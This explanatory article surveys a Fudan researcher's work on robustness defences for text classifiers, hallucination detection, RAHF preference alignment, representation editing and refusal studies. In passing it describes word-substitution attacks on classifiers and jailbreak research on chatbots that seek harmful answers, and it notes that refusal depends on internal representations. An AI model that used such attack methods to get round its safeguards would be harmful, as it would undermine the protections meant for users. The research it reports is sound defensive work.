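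The benchmark also showed that counting votes can mislead researchers who measure these defences. An attack such as TextFooler changes a word and keeps the change if the classifier becomes less confident. If the classifier reports only a count of votes, small changes often leave the count the same, and the attack gets stuck. RanMASK with 5% of the words hidden scored 68.6% under attack on AGNEWS when it counted votes, but 21.5% when it averaged the underlying scores. With so few words hidden, it can certify almost nothing. Zeng and colleagues recommend voting for real use, because it makes attacks harder, but averaging for research, and the benchmark table uses averaging.

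### Three more defences in 2022

Hsieh and Chang co-wrote three more papers in 2022, each changing a different part of the training. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained models to keep the information a task needs and discard clues that predict the answer but are easy to manipulate. They reported better accuracy under attack than any earlier defence, with almost no loss on unaltered text.

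The second paper gave some training examples more weight than others. The program learned these weights by checking its results on a small set of ordinary and adversarial examples, so it did not need an altered version of every training text. The third paper made small changes to the model's parameters during training. Combining these with changes to the embeddings gave the highest accuracy in the paper's tests on both ordinary and altered text.

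### Limits, and the step to large language models

All of these defences deal with small changes to a text. RanMASK's certificate compares two texts of the same length, word by word, so it covers replacements and misspellings but not added or deleted words. Very short texts are also a problem, and a two-word text can never be certified. Hiding one word leaves only one visible, so an attacker who alters either word can affect half of the copies.

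Repeated classification also takes a lot of computation. Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble runs the model 16 times for each text. RanMASK ran it 100 times per text in the tests against attacks. To certify a text, it used 1,000 runs to choose the label and another 5,000 to calculate the guarantee. That is practical for BERT or RoBERTa, which are tiny compared with today's LLMs, but a large model would need far more computation.

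*RobustMask* (2025) extends random masking from classifiers to neural ranking models, which order documents by relevance to a search query. Someone might alter a few words of a page to move it up the results. The defence makes many masked copies of the text, as RanMASK does, and combines the model's results into a ranking with its own certificate.

Chatbots are harder to protect in this way. RanMASK counts votes for a fixed set of labels, but a chatbot may give different correct answers to two copies of a question. The method could still suit an LLM that only has to choose between labels, such as "harmful" and "harmless", if the extra computation were acceptable. But people who want harmful answers from a chatbot can rewrite the whole request, and a guarantee against five altered words does not cover that. Zheng and his colleagues studied such attacks on LLMs in work published in 2025, looking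 for the cause in the models' internal representations.

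## Aligning language models through their internal representations

Zheng turned to LLMs in 2023. One of his first topics was hallucination, the tendency of these models to state falsehoods as fact. He was the corresponding author of *Hallucination Detection for Generative Large Language Models by Bayesian Sequential Estimation* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2023), which treats fact-checking as a decision about when to stop looking for evidence.

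### Checking claims one document at a time

Earlier fact-checking programs usually fetched the same number of documents for every claim. That wastes time on easy claims and may supply too little evidence for hard ones. Wang and colleagues' program fetches one web page at a time and decides after each one whether to fetch another.

GPT-3.5 first splits a sentence into smaller claims, each about one person or thing. A second language model then scores how strongly a page supports a claim. The program knows from labelled examples how often true and false claims receive each score, so it can update the probability π that the claim is true, starting from 0.5. It then compares two costs:

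Cost of stopping = the smaller of (1 − π) × C(miss) and π × C(false alarm)

Cost of continuing = C(search) + the expected cost of stopping after the next page

C(miss) is the penalty for accepting a false claim, C(false alarm) the penalty for rejecting a true one, and C(search) the penalty for fetching a page. Suppose that either mistake has a penalty of 10, a search has a penalty of 1, and a page supports 80% of true claims but only 20% of false ones. At the start, stopping has an expected penalty of 5. One page will move π to either 0.8 or 0.2, where stopping has an expected penalty of 2. With the search included, the total is 3, which is less than 5, so the program searches. If the page supports the claim, the program stops and accepts it, because stopping now has an expected penalty of 2 and another search would bring the total back to 3.

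The team tested the method on 1,908 sentences from 238 articles written by GPT-3. It did about as well as the earlier approach on single sentences and ranked whole passages by truthfulness more accurately, with a gain of 6.43% in rank correlation. It also needed fewer pages than a version that always fetched a fixed number. One weakness is that the calculation treats each page as independent evidence, although websites often copy from each other.

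### Teaching a model what people prefer

Fact-checking leaves the model itself unchanged. To change how a model answers, developers often use preference data: pairs of answers to the same question, with a label showing which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a separate reward model to give the preferred answers higher scores. The usual assumption is that the gap between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer the first answer:

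P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

With scores of 2 and 1, the probability is about 73%. The LLM then writes its own answers, and a learning algorithm, usually PPO, adjusts the LLM so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the LLM directly on the pairs, as *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) explains.

Zheng's main alignment paper is *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), presented at the ACL conference in 2024. The team argued that RLHF is unstable and expensive, while methods such as DPO expose the model directly to badly labelled pairs. Their alternative, Representation Alignment from Human Feedback (RAHF), uses preference data to find a direction in the model's hidden states, then steers the model in that direction.

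The idea came from representation engineering. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) describes this as finding how a model represents a concept, then altering that representation to control what the model does. To make a model more honest, for example, researchers can record its hidden states under an instruction to be honest and under an instruction to lie, then shift its hidden states by the difference. This requires a model that already has a usable representation of honesty. Liu and colleagues wanted to cover human preferences in general, which a model without alignment training may not represent clearly, so they added a teaching stage.

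### How RAHF works

The method has four steps:

1. Teach the preferences. In the version called RAHF-SCIT, a single model learns to follow two instructions. One tells it to be a good, respectful and honest assistant, and the other tells it to be a bad, disrespectful and dishonest one. Training makes preferred answers more likely under the first instruction and dispreferred answers more likely under the second. RAHF-Dual instead trains one model on the preferred answers and another on the dispreferred ones.
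2. Record the hidden states. The program feeds in the same question and answer twice, once with each instruction. RAHF-Dual gives the good instruction to the preferred model and the bad one to the dispreferred model. Because the answer is the same both times, the hidden states line up word by word.
3. Subtract the second set of hidden states from the first.
4. Train a small adapter that shifts the base model's hidden states by a multiple of this difference.

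The difference at layer l is:

v(l) = A(p⁺, π, l) − A(p⁻, π, l)

Here π is the model, not a probability, and A stands for its hidden states at layer l. The good and bad instructions are p⁺ and p⁻. The adapter is a LoRA, a set of small matrices that work alongside the model's frozen weights. Training reduces this loss:

L = ‖ A(p, π with adapter, l) − ( A(p, π base, l) + α v(l) ) ‖

The loss is the distance between the adapted model's hidden states and a target. The target is the base model's hidden states plus α times the difference between the hidden states under the good and bad instructions. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and is (0.5, 0.2) under the good instruction and (0.3, 0.3) under the bad one. The difference is (0.2, −0.1). With α at 5, the value that Liu and colleagues chose, a base state of (0.4, 0.6) gets a target of (1.4, 0.1). They applied the shift to every second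 layer from about the 10th to the 20th, out of 32.

### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023, on helpful and harmless dialogues from Anthropic. They then trained copies of the fine-tuned model with each method, using preference pairs from the UltraFeedback data set.

The table gives three measures. The first is the average score on six benchmarks covering subjects such as science, mathematics and truthfulness. The second, AlpacaEval, is the share of 805 answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model. For the third, MT-Bench, GPT-4 gives answers to 80 two-part questions a mark out of 10. Hindsight instruction relabelling (HIR) is the earlier method on which Liu and colleagues based the teaching stage of RAHF-SCIT.

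| Method | Six-benchmark average | AlpacaEval (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 54.94 | – | – |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 55.94 | 73.48 | 4.77 |
| HIR | 55.39 | 61.81 | 4.54 |
| RLHF | 56.22 | 44.69 | 4.78 |
| DPO | 56.50 | 83.68 | 5.68 |
| RAHF-Dual | 56.58 | 86.98 | 5.74 |
| RAHF-SCIT | 57.27 | 87.44 | 5.51 |

Six volunteers also compared 100 dialogues each. Against DPO, RAHF-SCIT won 41% of the comparisons, tied 38% and lost 21%. Against RLHF, it won 88% and lost 1%.

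The advantage over DPO in these tests is fairly small, and RAHF-SCIT scored below DPO on MT-Bench. About 70% of RAHF-SCIT's gain over the base model on the six benchmarks came from TruthfulQA, where its score rose from 42.71 to 52.34. That improvement is useful for an alignment method, but it is narrower than a general gain in ability.

RLHF scored 44.69% on AlpacaEval, far below the 73.48% from fine-tuning on the preferred answers. Liu and colleagues point out that RLHF is sensitive to its settings, and this run probably went badly. The comparison with DPO is therefore much better evidence for RAHF than its large win over RLHF.

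RAHF is sensitive to its settings too. Changing α from 5 to 1 lowered RAHF-SCIT's AlpacaEval score to 70.28%, and changing it to 10 lowered the score to 67.50%, both below plain fine-tuning. Yet its average across six benchmarks was highest with α at 10, so these benchmarks would have been a poor guide to the quality of its written answers. Moving the shift to later layers cut RAHF-Dual's AlpacaEval score from 86.98% to 26.93%.

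Liu and colleagues describe UltraFeedback as a record of human preferences, but its creators built it from AI feedback. An AI model supplied both the preferences and the AlpacaEval verdicts, which makes the volunteers' judgements especially valuable. The claim that RAHF copes better with bad labels is also more a motivation for the work than a result, because the team did not test the method on deliberately mislabelled pairs.

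Liu and colleagues tested only models of about seven billion parameters, which they list as a limitation. On a second model, Mistral-7B, RAHF-Dual scored 94.19% on AlpacaEval, compared with 91.63% for DPO.

### Later comparisons

The most useful outside test comes from Carnegie Mellon University. Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *DSPA*, ran RAHF-SCIT and DPO on three newer models while developing their own method, giving each method only 250 preference pairs. The "before" columns show the starting models, which had already had some fine-tuning on dialogues.

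| Model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, DPO | AlpacaEval, RAHF | MT-Bench, before | MT-Bench, DPO | MT-Bench, RAHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 17.54 | 15.42 | 19.13 | 3.91 | 3.91 | 3.71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.12 | 16.52 | 22.64 | 4.39 | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.47 | 16.84 | 23.48 | 4.12 | 4.34 | 4.52 |

A different AI judge graded AlpacaEval here, so the scores can't be compared with those from 2023. RAHF beat DPO on AlpacaEval for all three models and on MT-Bench for two. This is good evidence that the original advantage did not come only from the Fudan team's set-up, at least when preference data is scarce. But RAHF made the smallest model worse on MT-Bench than before training, and its score fell sharply with fewer than 250 preference pairs. It also lowered the two Gemma models' scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by about four to five points.

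Wedgwood and colleagues did not report results for RAHF with the full set of about 61,000 pairs. DPO improved a good deal on Qwen3-8B with that much data, reaching 24.60 on AlpacaEval and 5.52 on MT-Bench. It is unknown whether RAHF would keep its lead with the full set, or on models much larger than nine billion parameters.

Wedgwood and colleagues also describe RAHF as computationally heavy, whereas Liu and colleagues had presented it as efficient compared with RLHF. RAHF avoids RLHF's reward model and reinforcement learning, but it still has to fine-tune one or two whole models before it trains the adapter. Wedgwood and colleagues' method leaves the model's weights alone and changes its hidden states as it generates text. On Gemma-2-9B, RAHF took 11.5 times as long to prepare as their method and needed about four times as much memory.

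Other researchers have since developed more ways to align models through their hidden states. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) groups RAHF with several of these, including BiPO, which uses preference pairs to learn a list of numbers used to steer the model.

Across the field, Wehner and colleagues found that representation engineering controlled a model's behaviour better than fine-tuning in 18 comparisons, equally well in three and worse in five. They warn that the count is biased in favour of representation engineering because most of the results come from papers proposing such methods.

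### Fine-tuning with two lists of numbers

Much of the same Fudan team, with Zheng again as corresponding author, used hidden states to make fine-tuning cheaper. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Parameter Efficiency in Fine-tuning via Representation Editing*, left all of a model's weights frozen and learned two lists of numbers for each layer:

h₂ = s ⊙ h₁ + b

Here h₁ is the hidden state from the layer, s is a list of scaling factors, b is a list of amounts to add, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number. If h₁ is (2, −1), s is (1.1, 0.5) and b is (0.3, 0.2), the edited state is (2.5, −0.3). Every scaling factor starts at 1 and every added amount at 0, so the model behaves as before until training begins.

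LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. Representation editing trains two lists of that length per layer, or about 262,000 numbers in total (2 × 4,096 × 32). In the same experiment, LoRA trained 8.4 million and full fine-tuning 6.7 billion. Representation editing performed about as well on AlpacaEval with far fewer trainable numbers, scoring 81.69%, compared with 81.48% for LoRA and 80.93% for full fine-tuning. Its lead over LoRA amounts to only about two answers out of 805.

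With the medium-sized version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, the method scored lower than LoRA at describing restaurants from structured data (64.86 against 67.43). With RoBERTa, it did well on language-understanding tasks with little training data but fell behind on some of the larger ones. The added amounts mattered far more than the scaling. On three of these tasks, removing the added amounts lowered the average score from 82.4 to 70.0, while removing the scaling lowered it only to 81.1.

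Earlier methods had scaled hidden states in language models, and scaled and shifted them in image classifiers. Wu and colleagues applied the idea at only one point in each layer. Wehner and colleagues place this kind of method between representation engineering and ordinary fine-tuning, because it learns from desired outputs without identifying a concept inside the model. The method can be used for alignment, as it was with UltraFeedback, but it isn't specific to alignment.

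### Refusing the right requests

Two 2025 papers listed on Zheng's ACL Anthology page use hidden states to study refusals. In *Tell Me What You Don't Know*, Liu, An and colleagues looked at models that play a character. A model playing Sherlock Holmes, for instance, should not explain how to set up a smartphone. But a model that refuses too readily is a poor conversation partner, so it has to distinguish requests it should refuse from those it should answer.

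The team built a test with requests that conflict with the information in the prompt, requests that conflict with what the model learned in training, and ordinary requests that it should answer. Most models handled some kinds of conflict much better than others. The researchers found one region of the models' hidden states associated with refusing and another with answering directly. They then edited the hidden states of conflicting requests to move them into the refusal region, which improved refusals and preserved the models' general ability to play their roles.

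In *Revisiting Jailbreaking for Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues found that a model's ability to refuse harmful requests depends on identifiable patterns in its internal representations. They also warned about the misuse of open-source models.

### Zheng's other work since 2023

Alignment is only part of Zheng's recent research. Of the 13 papers from 2024 and 2025 on his ACL Anthology page, four involve studying or editing hidden states: one on RAHF, one on representation editing, and two on refusals. His papers on spiking neural networks are a separate line of work.

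Several of the others are about making LLMs cheaper or more useful. A 2024 paper compares ways of building retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. FastMCTS, from 2025, generates worked solutions for training models to reason. It produced over 30% more correct solutions than the usual method of sampling each attempt separately, and models trained on its data scored 3.9% higher. Another 2025 method, SATER, helps decide whether a small model can handle a question or a more expensive one is needed. It cut computing costs by more than half with comparable performance.

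Two of Zheng's papers deal with privacy in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. The server normally sends each device a copy of the model, which the model's owner may want to protect. Zheng and his co-authors proposed sending a degraded copy that is still good enough for training. The 2025 version of the method hides some of the model's parameters at random and stores the rest less precisely.

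TripTailor, also from 2025, tests whether LLMs can plan personalised trips using more than 500,000 real places. Fewer than 10% of the plans from the best models of the time matched human quality. As of May 2026, the Anthology page listed no 2026 papers, but ACL and EMNLP, where Zheng often publishes, take place later in the year.

Zheng does not mention AI risk in his biography on Fudan's website, and he expresses the safety concerns in the papers jointly with his co-authors. In the RAHF paper, they say they want better control of LLMs because the models can give harmful, biased or illegal answers, and they hope their work will lead to more controllable AI and cheaper training.
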